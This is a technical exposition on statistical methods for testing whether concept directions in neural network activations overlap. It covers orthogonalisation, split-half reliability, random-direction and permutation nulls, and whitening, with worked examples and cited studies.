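Some researchers adjust the estimated directions instead of collecting new data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, and their estimated directions are similar. Rane and colleagues describe them as nearly the same direction, though Erogullari and colleagues don't state the cosine for this pair. Across all 40 attributes, the cosines between mean differences in an image classifier largely followed the correlations between the labels, with one block of attributes associated with men and another with women.

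Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of a concept as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its direction and all the others. A value of 1 means the direction is at right angles to every other. Because the score is an average, it can be high even when two concepts share a direction. Among 40 concepts, one that has the same direction as another and is orthogonal to the remaining 38 still scores 0.97.

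To separate the directions, they add a penalty to the loss that they minimise when estimating them:

loss = estimation error + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of cosines between them. I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts. α sets the penalty's weight, and a researcher can give chosen pairs extra weight.

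In two image classifiers, the directions became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 rounds of optimisation. Erogullari and colleagues measured how well the directions still detected their concepts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than one without it. Average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. It fell most for "Young" and improved for "Pale Skin". In a separate test over a wide range of α, values between 0.0001 and 1 gave orthogonal directions with good AUROC, but AUROC dropped steeply at larger values.

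The new directions also steered better. In an image generator, adding the original necktie direction produced moustaches and glasses as well as neckties, while adding the orthogonalised direction mostly produced neckties. The evidence for this is a set of example images, but Erogullari and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They printed a timestamp on 40% of images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to 50% of images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the formula above, the timestamp direction should contain about 0.4 of the box direction. Removing the original timestamp direction from the classifier's activations badly reduced its accuracy on clean images, while removing the orthogonalised direction gave good accuracy on both clean and timestamped images.

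This doesn't show that the network represented the concepts separately. There are thousands of coordinates and only 40 concepts, so a set of orthogonal directions always exists, and training with a large enough penalty will produce one. Erogullari and colleagues expect an extremely large α to give random orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts.

Orthogonality is weak evidence that a network represents two concepts separately, because orthogonalising their estimated directions can hide a real overlap. For the contaminated estimates (0, 2, 1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2, 2, 0), the nearest orthogonal pair of equal length points along axes 2 and 3, which are the true directions in that example. But a network could represent two concepts along those two vectors even when their labels are independent, and orthogonalising would still return axes 2 and 3. In the timestamp experiment, separating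 the directions was reasonable because the timestamp and the box were separate objects by construction. For sentiment and toxicity, nobody knows in advance whether separating their directions would be reasonable.

The orthogonalisation method also matters. Subtracting from δB its component along δA leaves δA contaminated with 0.6 of B. It also turns δB into a multiple of δB − 0.6·δA, and steering towards B with the resulting vector would push A down.

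AUROC can't show whether a direction detects only its own concept if the test images have the same associations as the training images. A necktie direction that partly detects beards can still score well on photographs in which the two co-occur. A better test would use bearded people without neckties and clean-shaven people with neckties. *MANCE* (2026), a study of removing concepts from activations, suggests another check. For each CelebA attribute it removes, it tests the effect on the five most correlated attributes and the five least correlated. If only the correlated attributes degrade, the method has probably removed more than its target.

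### Why one concept at a time is not enough

Rane and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is to analyse each concept separately. A probe for beards may succeed by detecting neckties, masculinity or anything else that occurs with beards, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much beards contribute. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The formula for the contaminated δA is an example, because regressing activations on the label for A and leaving out B gives the mean difference.

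The ICON method jointly analyses all the labelled concepts and the outcome the network predicts. It looks for combinations of concepts that vary with combinations of activation coordinates, and divides the explained variance in each layer among the concepts. When two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight in the combination. It also reports the variance that no concept explains.

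Rane and colleagues tested ICON on generated images, where they knew which concepts mattered. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, but some of these were correlated with concepts that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to these irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON was more accurate than seven other methods in the two hidden layers examined, but an ordinary regression method did slightly better at the network's final output.

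Rane and colleagues avoided the difficulty in Nicolson and colleagues' study by using the same network throughout an experiment with skin-cancer images. They trained a classifier without any images that showed the edge of a microscope lens, so it couldn't have learned to use the edge as a sign of melanoma. They then added an artificial lens edge to test images and increased its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation increased, the lens edge's share of the total importance rose to as much as 12% when measured with linear probes, but it was less than 1% in the last two layers when measured with ICON. Scores based on mean differences also stayed high, so switching from probe weights to mean differences doesn't solve the problem.

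Rane and colleagues also audited a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. A linear probe assigned importance to sex, body mass index and other health measures, but ICON identified sex as the main factor. When they trained a new model on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. Balancing the data provided the stronger evidence here because it tested ICON's explanation directly.

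Joint analysis still can't recover information that the data don't contain. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, variance shared between correlated concepts can't be uniquely assigned to one of them, and assigning it to the stronger one is a convention that reduces false alarms. A weaker concept that the network uses may therefore be assigned too little variance. ICON also measures shares of variance rather than angles. To measure overlap, a researcher can regress the activations on both labels together and compare the two coefficient vectors. In a balanced crossed design, these equal δA and δB above. In unbalanced data, the regression depends on the rare combinations and on the assumption that effects add.

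### Checking that each direction is reproducible

Even with independent labels, a direction estimated from too few inputs may be mostly noise. To measure this with split-half reliability, the researcher divides the inputs into two halves, estimates the concept's direction from each, and takes the cosine between the estimates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does this for pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. It keeps each topic within one half, because a topic in both halves could make the estimates agree for reasons unrelated to sentiment. High probe accuracy does not replace this check, because a concept can be easy to detect even when its estimated direction varies from sample to sample.

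Noise lowers the cosine even between estimates of the same direction. Each estimate is the true direction plus an error. The errors in two independent samples don't align on average, so they add nothing to the expected dot product, but they make both vectors longer. If the average squared length of the error is N, the cosine is roughly

r = |δ|² / (|δ|² + N), with N = tr(Σ)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of inputs with and without the concept.

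In the running example, the true δA is (0, 2, 0, 0), so |δA|² is 4, and tr(Σ) is 103. With 20 inputs per class, N is 10.3 and r is about 0.28, so two concepts with identical directions would appear to have little in common. With 2,000 inputs per class, r rises to 0.97. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly compares the cosine between two directions with their split-half reliabilities instead of with 1.

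We can also correct the cosine for noise:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(rA·rB),

where rA and rB are the two reliabilities. An observed cosine of 0.14 with reliabilities of 0.28 becomes 0.5. The reliabilities have to refer to samples of the same size as those behind the observed cosine, but each half has only half the inputs. If the cosine between halves is r½, the reliability of the full sample is 2r½/(1 + r½). In the example, halves of 10 inputs per class give about 0.16, which converts to 0.28. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies both formulas to correlations, and they carry over to cosines when the errors are independent and average to zero.

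*From Stories to Features* (2026) estimates each of 1,036 concept directions twice, from separate halves of the data. Each half has 500 stories for each side of a contrast such as warmth and coldness. The study compares the agreement between a concept's two estimates with the concept's cosine to the nearest other concept. That cosine also uses directions from different halves, so shared errors can't raise it. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so even the closest pairs were distinguishable.

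The correction works poorly when the reliabilities are low. If both are 0.1, an observed cosine of 0.12 becomes 1.2, which is impossible. The correction can also fail when most of the noise lies along one axis. In the running example with 20 inputs per class, the errors on axis 1 are so large that a single pair of estimates can have a cosine near 1 or −1, whatever the true directions are. Here, collecting more data helps more than applying a correction. With 2,000 inputs per class, the standard error on axis 1 is 0.45 in each half, so the difference of 3 in Case A would appear in both halves if it were real and in neither if it came from chance in the original small sample.

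A reproducible direction can still be wrong. If B appears in 80% of the examples with A and 20% of those without it, both halves of the data give nearly the same mixture of the two concepts' directions. With enough data, the reliabilities therefore approach 1, and the corrected cosine stays at 0.88 instead of falling to 0.

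## Testing the raw overlap against chance: random directions and shuffled labels

A cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions can be strong evidence of overlap or no evidence at all, depending on how often unrelated directions reach 0.3. Researchers therefore compare the measured cosine with a null, the distribution of cosines expected by chance. They can build one by drawing random directions, or by shuffling the concept labels and estimating the directions again. Each null keeps some features of the data and destroys others, so the same cosine can be significant against one null but not the other.

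### Directions with no preferred orientation

The isotropic null consists of cosines between directions drawn uniformly at random. It keeps only the number of coordinates, d, and discards the labels and the activation covariance.

We can find the cosine's spread by rotating the axes so that one of the two directions lies along axis 1. Its cosine with a random unit vector u is then u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine's distribution is symmetric around 0, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean.

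This test is easy to pass in a large network because real activations don't vary equally in all directions, but it's still useful for ruling out the simplest explanation. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, applied it to a network that compresses a molecule, written as a string of symbols, into 256 numbers and then reconstructs the string. They fitted linear probes for 15 chemical properties, such as molecular weight, and for four nuisance factors: string length, number of branch symbols, number of ring symbols, and symbol variety. Overlap between the two groups matters because a direction for molecular weight that actually tracks string length would be a poor tool for designing molecules.

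For each property, Elabid and colleagues took the largest absolute cosine with any of the four nuisance directions. They did the same for random directions, which matters because taking the largest of four raises the value expected by chance. In 256 coordinates, the median absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.04, but the median of the largest of four is about 0.09 if the four nuisance directions are orthogonal. The median for the real properties was far above the random values.

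They then residualised each property by predicting it from the four nuisance factors, and refitted the probe to the part the prediction missed. The median alignment fell but stayed above the random values, so residualising removed only some of the overlap with the nuisance factors.

The isotropic null can't explain the remaining overlap. It could come from a nuisance effect that residualising missed, from chemistry that really does go with longer strings, or from uneven variation in the 256 numbers. Elabid and colleagues also shuffled the property labels, and the probes' accuracy fell to about zero. This confirms that the original probes had learned something about the properties, but it doesn't test the overlap, because the researchers didn't recompute the cosines with the shuffled labels.

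One pair of properties in the same study has a large cosine whose cause is unclear. The numbers of spiro atoms and bridgehead atoms, two features of joined rings, have a correlation of only 0.03 across molecules, but their probe directions have a cosine of 0.60. That is almost ten standard deviations from the mean under the isotropic null, and the labels are too weakly correlated to explain it. Elabid and colleagues suggest that the network groups rare ring features together. However, the two probes explain only 9% and 15% of the variance in their properties, and uneven variation in the activations could produce the same cosine.

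### Directions with the data's covariance

The covariance-matched null accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others. Each null value is the cosine between two independent vectors, u and v, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the activations' covariance Σ. This keeps the variance and correlations of the activations but discards the labels.

Its spread follows in three steps:

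1. For a fixed v, the dot product u·v has mean 0 and variance vᵀΣv. Averaged over v, this variance is tr(Σ²).
2. The squared length of each vector averages tr(Σ). If the lengths don't vary much, the cosine is roughly u·v / tr(Σ).
3. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about √tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ), which is 1/√(effective dimension).

If variance is equal in all directions, the effective dimension is d and the cosine between random directions has the isotropic standard deviation, 1/√d. But with an effective dimension of 20, the standard deviation is 0.22, whatever the number of coordinates. A cosine of 0.3 is then 1.3 standard deviations from zero, and about 18% of random pairs have a cosine of at least 0.3 in absolute value.

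In Quemy's measurements, the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B has an effective dimension of 19, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.017 under the isotropic null. In Pythia-70m, whose activations have fewer coordinates but vary more evenly across directions, the figures are 0.09 and 0.04.

Σ is a natural choice for mean differences because the sampling error in δ has covariance Σ multiplied by a factor that depends on the sample size, and this factor cancels in a cosine. A covariance-matched direction is therefore like the mean difference between two groups of inputs drawn from the same distribution. Σ should be the within-class covariance, since the total covariance also includes the concepts' own effects.

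Probe weights need a different null, because the sampling error in Σ⁻¹δ has covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹ and so is largest along the axes where activations vary least. Random directions drawn with covariance Σ vary most along other axes, so they misrepresent this error. In the running example, the effective dimension is 1.06 for Σ but 3.02 for Σ⁻¹.

Neuroscientists have used covariance-matched nulls for years. In 2016, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether neural activity in the motor cortex of monkeys occupied the same dimensions when the monkeys were preparing to reach as when they were reaching. For comparison, they drew random subspaces (sets of several directions) with the data's covariance. The preparation and movement subspaces were less aligned than the random ones, which supported the conclusion that the two phases use largely separate dimensions.

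How surprising near-orthogonality is depends on the null. Under the isotropic null, it is expected, because unrelated directions are usually close to orthogonal. For single directions with d = 4,096, about 48% of isotropic pairs have an absolute cosine below 0.01. With an effective dimension of 20, fewer than 4% of covariance-matched pairs do. A researcher who claims that a network keeps two concepts apart can therefore get better evidence by testing against the covariance-matched null.

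Approximating the standard deviation of the cosine as 1/√(effective dimension) is inaccurate when one direction dominates, because the lengths of the random vectors then vary a lot. In the running example, the approximation gives 0.97, but the true value is 0.83. About 76% of covariance-matched pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.69, compared with 20% of isotropic pairs, so the cosine of 0.69 in Case A is not unusual.

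The same is true of Case B, where the cosine is also 0.69 but comes from axis 4, along which activations vary little. Neither null distinguishes the two cases, because both depend only on the size of the cosine, not on the axis that produces it.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation null keeps the actual activations and destroys the link between them and one concept's labels. The test for concepts A and B works as follows:

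1. Estimate the directions for A and B from separate inputs, and compute their cosine.
2. Shuffle A's labels among the inputs used for A, so that the same number of inputs have each label.
3. Estimate A's direction again from the shuffled labels, with the same method, including any rescaling or penalty.
4. Compute the cosine between this new direction and the original direction for B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

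The p-value is

p = (1 + exceedances) / (1 + number of shuffles),

where an exceedance is a shuffled cosine at least as large in absolute value as the real one. The 1 on each line counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, which prevents a p-value of zero. Separate inputs matter in step 1 because shuffling would also break up an error that the two estimates share, and the real cosine would then stand out for the wrong reason.

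With 100 shuffles, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/101, or 0.0099. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports p < 0.0001 from 100 random draws, which is below that minimum. Shi estimated two directions in Qwen2.5-7B, one for whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and one for whether the judgment is permissive or prohibitive. Shi then steered with one direction at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, swapped them, and measured how much the order changed the model's answers. The average change was 0.719, compared with 0.915 (standard deviation 0.134) for 100 pairs of random directions.

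The real pair was at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, so about eight random pairs were at least as insensitive to order, and the p-value is about 9/101, or 0.09. A normal approximation gives much the same answer, since 0.719 is 1.46 standard deviations below the random average. A p-value below 0.0001 would need at least 10,000 random pairs, none of them as insensitive to order as the real pair. Shi concludes that the two directions are significantly less sensitive to order than random pairs and takes this as a sign of independent pathways, but the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value would be calculated the same way for a cosine, or with shuffled labels instead of random directions.

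Small datasets also limit the number of different shuffles. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) averages a model's activations within each of eight conditions of a learning task. There are only 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four, so a permutation test on these averages couldn't give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029.

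Testing many pairs of concepts requires many more shuffles. Forty concepts form 780 pairs, and about 39 of them would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. No pair can pass unless the smallest p-value is below 0.05/780, which takes at least 15,600 shuffles.

### Shuffling within groups and within pairs

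If A and B co-occur in the data, the researcher should shuffle A's labels separately among inputs with B and among inputs without B. The shuffled estimate of A's direction then includes the same amount of δB as the real one, so co-occurrence raises the real and shuffled cosines alike.

This works only if the estimate of δB is free of A. If it comes from the same unbalanced data, it includes some of δA, and the real labels will still produce a larger cosine than the shuffled ones. Estimating δB from balanced data, or with the formulas for a crossed design, avoids this problem.

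When prompts come in matched pairs, one with the concept and one without, the natural shuffle swaps the two labels within each pair at random. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i. Swapping the labels changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, so a shuffled mean difference is the average of the dᵢ with random signs. Topics stay matched because every difference still compares two versions of the same prompt. The test assumes that if the concept has no effect on the activations, either member of a pair is equally likely to have either label.

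### Why more data doesn't narrow the null

An average of the differences dᵢ with random signs can still point in almost the same direction as the original mean difference. If all the dᵢ were identical, every such average would be a multiple of the original, so their cosine would always be 1 or −1. The averages would be much shorter, but cosine doesn't depend on length.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-14B. To build a steering vector against sycophancy, they averaged the difference in layer 28 activations across 128 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response agreed with a user and the other disagreed. They also drew 320 directions from each of three null distributions. Isotropic directions were equally likely to point any way, PCA directions were random combinations of the eight highest-variance directions in the activations, and sign-randomised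 directions were averages of the same 128 differences with random signs.

The table gives the spread of the cosine between each type of null direction and the steering vector. Luo and colleagues also steered the model with every direction, scaling each one to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The last two columns compare the resulting shifts away from sycophantic answers. The p-values are Holm-corrected for three tests.

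| Null | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosines of 0.5 or more | Steering effects at least as large as the real one | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| PCA subspace | 0.34 | 8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 25% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The isotropic spread matches 1/√d, where d is Qwen3-14B's 5,120 coordinates. The PCA spread would be 1/√8, or 0.35, if the steering vector lay entirely within the eight-dimensional subspace. The measured 0.34 implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lies along the eight directions in which activations vary most.

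For sign-randomised directions, Luo and colleagues derived a formula. Let u be the unit vector along the original mean difference and n the number of pairs. With random signs, the component of the average along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The length of the average is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

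(This A is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to concept A.) The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs won't generally narrow the null distribution. In the case above, A is 0.606 and the measured spread is 0.577. Luo and colleagues also compared A with simulated spreads for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, using only Qwen models. The spreads ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A correlated with them at 0.98, with an average error of 0.075.

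The four sign-randomised directions that steered at least as well as the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so it isn't surprising that they worked. Luo and colleagues point out that this similarity doesn't invalidate the p-value of 0.016, which depends only on whether the labels within a pair are exchangeable. It does limit the conclusion, because many of the comparison directions still contain much of the concept.

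An initial run with 100 directions per null couldn't have met the planned threshold of 0.01, because with three tests the smallest possible corrected p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 directions it is 3/321, or about 0.0093, just below the threshold.

SteerCheck measures how closely null directions align with a single steering vector and doesn't estimate the overlap between two concepts, but its formula can also be used for two concepts. If u is the unit vector along δB and the dᵢ are the differences for concept A, the same ratio predicts the spread of the cosine between sign-randomised versions of δA and the real δB. If B's direction is a typical draw from the data's covariance, the predicted spread is about 1/√(effective dimension), as under the covariance-matched null. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the ratio and the distribution of null cosines with any such test, which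 requires no further model runs.

### Testing the dot product instead

The remedy is to test a quantity that keeps the length. The dot product δA·δB is suitable because its shuffled values shrink as the sample grows. It also equals the amount A changes the score of a probe with weights δB, so a permutation test of the dot product tests for cross-talk of A on that probe.

In Case A, about three quarters of shuffles give an absolute cosine of at least 0.69, because δB and the shuffled δA both lie mostly along axis 1. This remains true with 2,000 inputs per class, even if the difference of 3 on axis 1 is real, and the cosine test can't detect this overlap at any sample size.

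The measured dot product is 9, and whether it stands out from chance depends on the sample size. With 20 inputs per class, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of 9.5, so 9 could easily be chance. With 2,000 per class, the standard deviation is 0.96, so if the dot product stayed at 9, it would be more than nine standard deviations from zero.

Both tests separate Case B from Case A. A shuffled δA still lies mostly along axis 1, but in Case B the real δB has no component there. With 20 inputs per class, only about 4% of shuffles reach a cosine of 0.69, and the dot product of 9 is almost five standard deviations from the shuffled mean. The random-direction nulls couldn't separate the two cases because they replaced both concept directions with random ones.

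The dot product is the better quantity to test, but the cosine is still useful for reporting the size of the overlap. Both are zero in Case C, so neither can detect anything there.

### Repeating every step that used the labels

Step 3 of the procedure re-estimates the direction after each shuffle. The permutation tests in *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) show that skipping this re-estimation can make a weak result look overwhelming. The researchers had language models answer questions in 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. They averaged the activations for each role and defined an axis as the mean over the two highest levels minus the mean over the two lowest.

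The study reports that, in Qwen3-8B, this axis has a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component, the direction along which the 75 role averages vary most. The roles' positions along the axis also have a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels. Qin and colleagues calculated p-values for both results in this model, using 20,000 random relabellings for each of four nulls.

| Null | Is the axis rebuilt? | p for cosine | p for rank correlation |
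|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all 75 levels | Yes | 0.0011 | 0.13 |
| Shuffle only the 60 roles that define the axis | Yes | 0.0026 | 0.15 |
| Compare random groups of 30 roles | Yes | 0.0014 | 0.13 |
| Keep the real axis and shuffle the levels | No | not applicable | 0.00005 |

The rank correlation looks extremely significant when every shuffle of the labels uses the real axis. But when each shuffle gets its own axis, about 13% of random assignments do at least as well as the real levels. An axis built from labels will separate those labels to some extent even if they are meaningless, particularly with 75 points in thousands of dimensions. Reusing the real axis gives this advantage only to the real labels. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same pattern, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09 for the rebuilt axes. Qin and colleagues report both kinds of test and say that the rank evidence is weaker when they rebuild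 the axis.

The cosine of 0.972 passes the stricter tests, but by much less than the isotropic null suggests. Under that null, it is about 62 standard deviations from zero, because Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. However, the role averages have an effective dimension of only 3.4, and their first principal component holds 52.6% of the variance, so a contrast between two random groups of roles typically has a cosine of about √0.526, or 0.7, with that component. About one relabelling in a thousand matches the real cosine, which is still good evidence.

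### What a rejection proves

Rejecting a null shows only that the explanation built into it is inadequate. The nulls for overlap between concepts A and B compare as follows.

| Null | What a rejection counts against | What could still explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Directions with no preferred orientation | Uneven variance, sampling error, co-occurring labels, nuisance factors |
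| Covariance-matched | Overlap of the size that uneven variance usually produces | Co-occurring labels, nuisance factors |
| Shuffled labels | Sampling error in A's direction | Co-occurring labels, nuisance factors |
| Labels shuffled within levels of B | Co-occurrence of A and B as well | Nuisance factors |

None of the tests in the table can rule out a nuisance factor as the cause of an overlap. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the concept, but also their link to anything else that differs between the groups. Suppose axis 4 of the running example represents prompt length, and that polite prompts and technical prompts are both longer than the prompts they are contrasted with. Case B would then be an overlap caused entirely by length. After shuffling, the two groups for politeness have about the same average length, so the shuffled directions contain little of axis 4. The overlap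 from the real labels is therefore clearly larger than the shuffled overlaps, and the test rejects the null as firmly as it would for two concepts that share a representation.

Sign flips within pairs have the same weakness. In the SteerCheck data, the response with the desired behaviour always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". The mean difference therefore includes the difference between those words and any difference in sycophancy, and flipping signs removes both. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether this affected their results, because no pair had these words the other way round.

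A researcher who has measured the nuisance factor can hold it roughly fixed during the shuffle. For prompt length, this means sorting the prompts into narrow length bands and shuffling labels only within each band, and also within levels of B if the concepts co-occur. The shuffled groups then differ in length about as much as the real ones, so overlap caused by length also appears in the null. If every polite prompt is longer than every rude one, no band contains both labels and shuffling changes nothing. The data then can't separate politeness from length, and the researcher has to write new prompts.

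A small p-value doesn't mean that the overlap is large. With enough inputs, the dot-product test will detect a cosine of 0.02, which may have no practical importance. Nor does a large p-value show that two concepts are separate. Shi's evidence that the two moral directions are separate includes a correlation of 0.030 between their scores, with a p-value of 0.43. A study too small to detect anything could produce the same p-value. With Shi's 720 examples, though, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.10, which rules out a strong correlation between the scores.

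## Whitening the activations and recomputing the overlap

Whitening changes the coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. A step of length 1 is then one standard deviation in any direction. The whitened cosine is the ordinary cosine in these new coordinates. It measures how much two concepts would overlap if the activations varied equally in every direction, and it can detect the overlap in Case C, where the raw cosine and the dot product are both zero. Comparing a raw cosine with a null can show that uneven variance would often produce a cosine that large, but it can't do either of these things.

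### The calculation

To find the whitened cosine of two mean differences, δA and δB:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting from each one the average over inputs with the same concept labels. Only the variation within classes remains.
2. Estimate the within-class covariance Σ, not the total covariance, by averaging the products of each pair of centred coordinates.
3. Take the eigendecomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one.
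4. Form W = Σ^(-1/2) = UΛ^(-1/2)Uᵀ. Multiplying by W rotates a vector onto the directions in U, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the result back.
5. Compute WδA and WδB. There is no need to transform every activation, because the difference between two whitened averages is W times the difference between the original averages.
6. Take the cosine between WδA and WδB.

The whitened activations have covariance WΣWᵀ, which works out as UΛ^(-1/2)·Λ·Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ = UUᵀ = I, as required.

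This version of whitening is called ZCA, or zero-phase component analysis. The name goes back to *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (1997), in which Bell and Sejnowski compared the image filters learned by independent component analysis with those from PCA and ZCA.

As a two-dimensional example of whitening, suppose each coordinate has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4. The activations vary most along (1, 1), with variance 9, and least along (1, −1), with variance 1. Steps 3 and 4 give a matrix W with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3).

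If concept A moves only the first coordinate, with δA = (3, 0), and concept B moves only the second, with δB = (0, 3), the raw cosine is 0. The whitened differences are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of −0.8. The two concepts move activations the same way along (1, 1) and opposite ways along (1, −1). These contributions cancel in the original coordinates. But the standard deviation of the activations is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), so whitening gives the opposing contribution more weight.

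The negative cosine means that B lowers the score of the best linear probe for A. That probe is Σ⁻¹δA = (5/3, −4/3), which subtracts the second coordinate to cancel noise. A raises the score by 5, but B raises the second coordinate and so lowers the score by 4. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would have left the cosine at 0, because both coordinates have the same standard deviation.

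### The running example after whitening

In the running example Σ is diag(100, 1, 1, 1), so W is diag(0.1, 1, 1, 1). Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the others unchanged.

| | WδA | WδB | Dot product | Squared length of each | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (0.3, 2, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0, 2, 0) | 0.09 | 4.09 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Case B | (0, 2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2, 3) | 9 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
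| Case C | (0.3, 2, 0, 3) | (−0.3, 0, 2, 3) | 8.91 | 13.09 | 0 | 0.68 |

In Case A, whitening removes almost all of the overlap, leaving a cosine of 0.02. Both concepts shift axis 1 by 3, but this is only 0.3 standard deviations, compared with a shift of 2 standard deviations on each concept's own axis. The whitened cosine would still be 0.02 if a sample of 2,000 inputs per class confirmed the shift of 3, so whitening doesn't settle whether that shift is real. Overlap along a high-variance axis can remain after whitening if the shared shift is large enough. If both concepts shifted axis 1 by 30, or three standard deviations, the raw cosine would be 0.996 and the whitened cosine 0.69.

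In Case B, whitening leaves the overlap unchanged because the mean differences lie entirely on axes with variance 1. Neither whitening nor the null tests can show whether the shared shift on axis 4 comes from a nuisance factor or a shared representation.

In Case C, whitening reduces axis 1's contribution to the dot product from −9 to −0.09, so it no longer cancels the 9 from axis 4. This exposes an overlap almost as large as in Case B. A researcher who looked only for high raw cosines would miss this pair.

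The permutation test can detect the overlap in Case C if it uses the whitened dot product instead of the raw one. With 20 inputs per class, and Σ estimated from separate inputs so that shuffling doesn't affect it, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 1.8. The observed value of 8.91 is almost five standard deviations from zero. Whitening also removes the need to choose between the covariance-matched and isotropic random-direction nulls, because a random direction drawn with covariance Σ becomes isotropic once whitened.

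### Probe weights need a different transformation

A probe has to give the same scores before and after the change of coordinates. If z = Wx is a whitened activation, then

wᵀx = wᵀW⁻¹Wx = (W⁻ᵀw)ᵀz,

where W⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of W. The weights therefore become W⁻ᵀw, while a mean difference becomes Wδ. For ZCA, W⁻ᵀ is Σ^(1/2), so whitening multiplies each weight by a standard deviation where it divides a mean difference by one. In the running example, an activation that is 10 units above average on axis 1 becomes 1 unit above average, so its weight has to be ten times as large to produce the same score.

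The two rules lead to different formulas for the whitened cosine. A valid whitening matrix satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so

mean differences: δAᵀΣ⁻¹δB / √(δAᵀΣ⁻¹δA · δBᵀΣ⁻¹δB)

probe weights: wAᵀΣwB / √(wAᵀΣwA · wBᵀΣwB).

The formula for probe weights gives the correlation between the two probes' scores within classes. The formula for mean differences compares the concepts' effects, measured in standard deviations.

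The two formulas agree when the probe weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting these weights into the second formula gives wAᵀΣwB = δAᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δB = δAᵀΣ⁻¹δB, and the terms in the denominator change in the same way. The whitened vectors are also identical, since W⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹δ = W⁻ᵀWᵀWδ = Wδ. Whitening leaves no correlated noise to cancel, so the best way to detect a concept is to measure movement along its mean difference. Case A's whitened cosine of 0.02 therefore equals the correlation between the scores of its Σ⁻¹δ probes.

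Multiplying probe weights by Σ^(-1/2), as if they were mean differences, is an easy mistake. The table shows the result in Case A for three kinds of probe.

| Probe weights | Correct: Σ^(1/2)w | Mistaken: Σ^(-1/2)w |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| (Σ + 100I)⁻¹δ | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| Σ⁻¹δ | 0.022 | 0.000002 |

The mistake leaves the weight on axis 1 a hundred times too small relative to the others. For probes with weights δ, it gives a plausible cosine of 0.022 even though the two sets of scores are almost identical. It can also hide a large overlap between well-made probes. If both concepts shift axis 1 by 30, the Σ⁻¹δ probes have weights (0.3, 2, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 2, 0). Their correct whitened cosine is 0.69, but the mistaken calculation gives 0.0002. Scoring a few activations with both the original and the transformed weights can reveal the error, because the scores should match apart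 from a constant that comes from centring.

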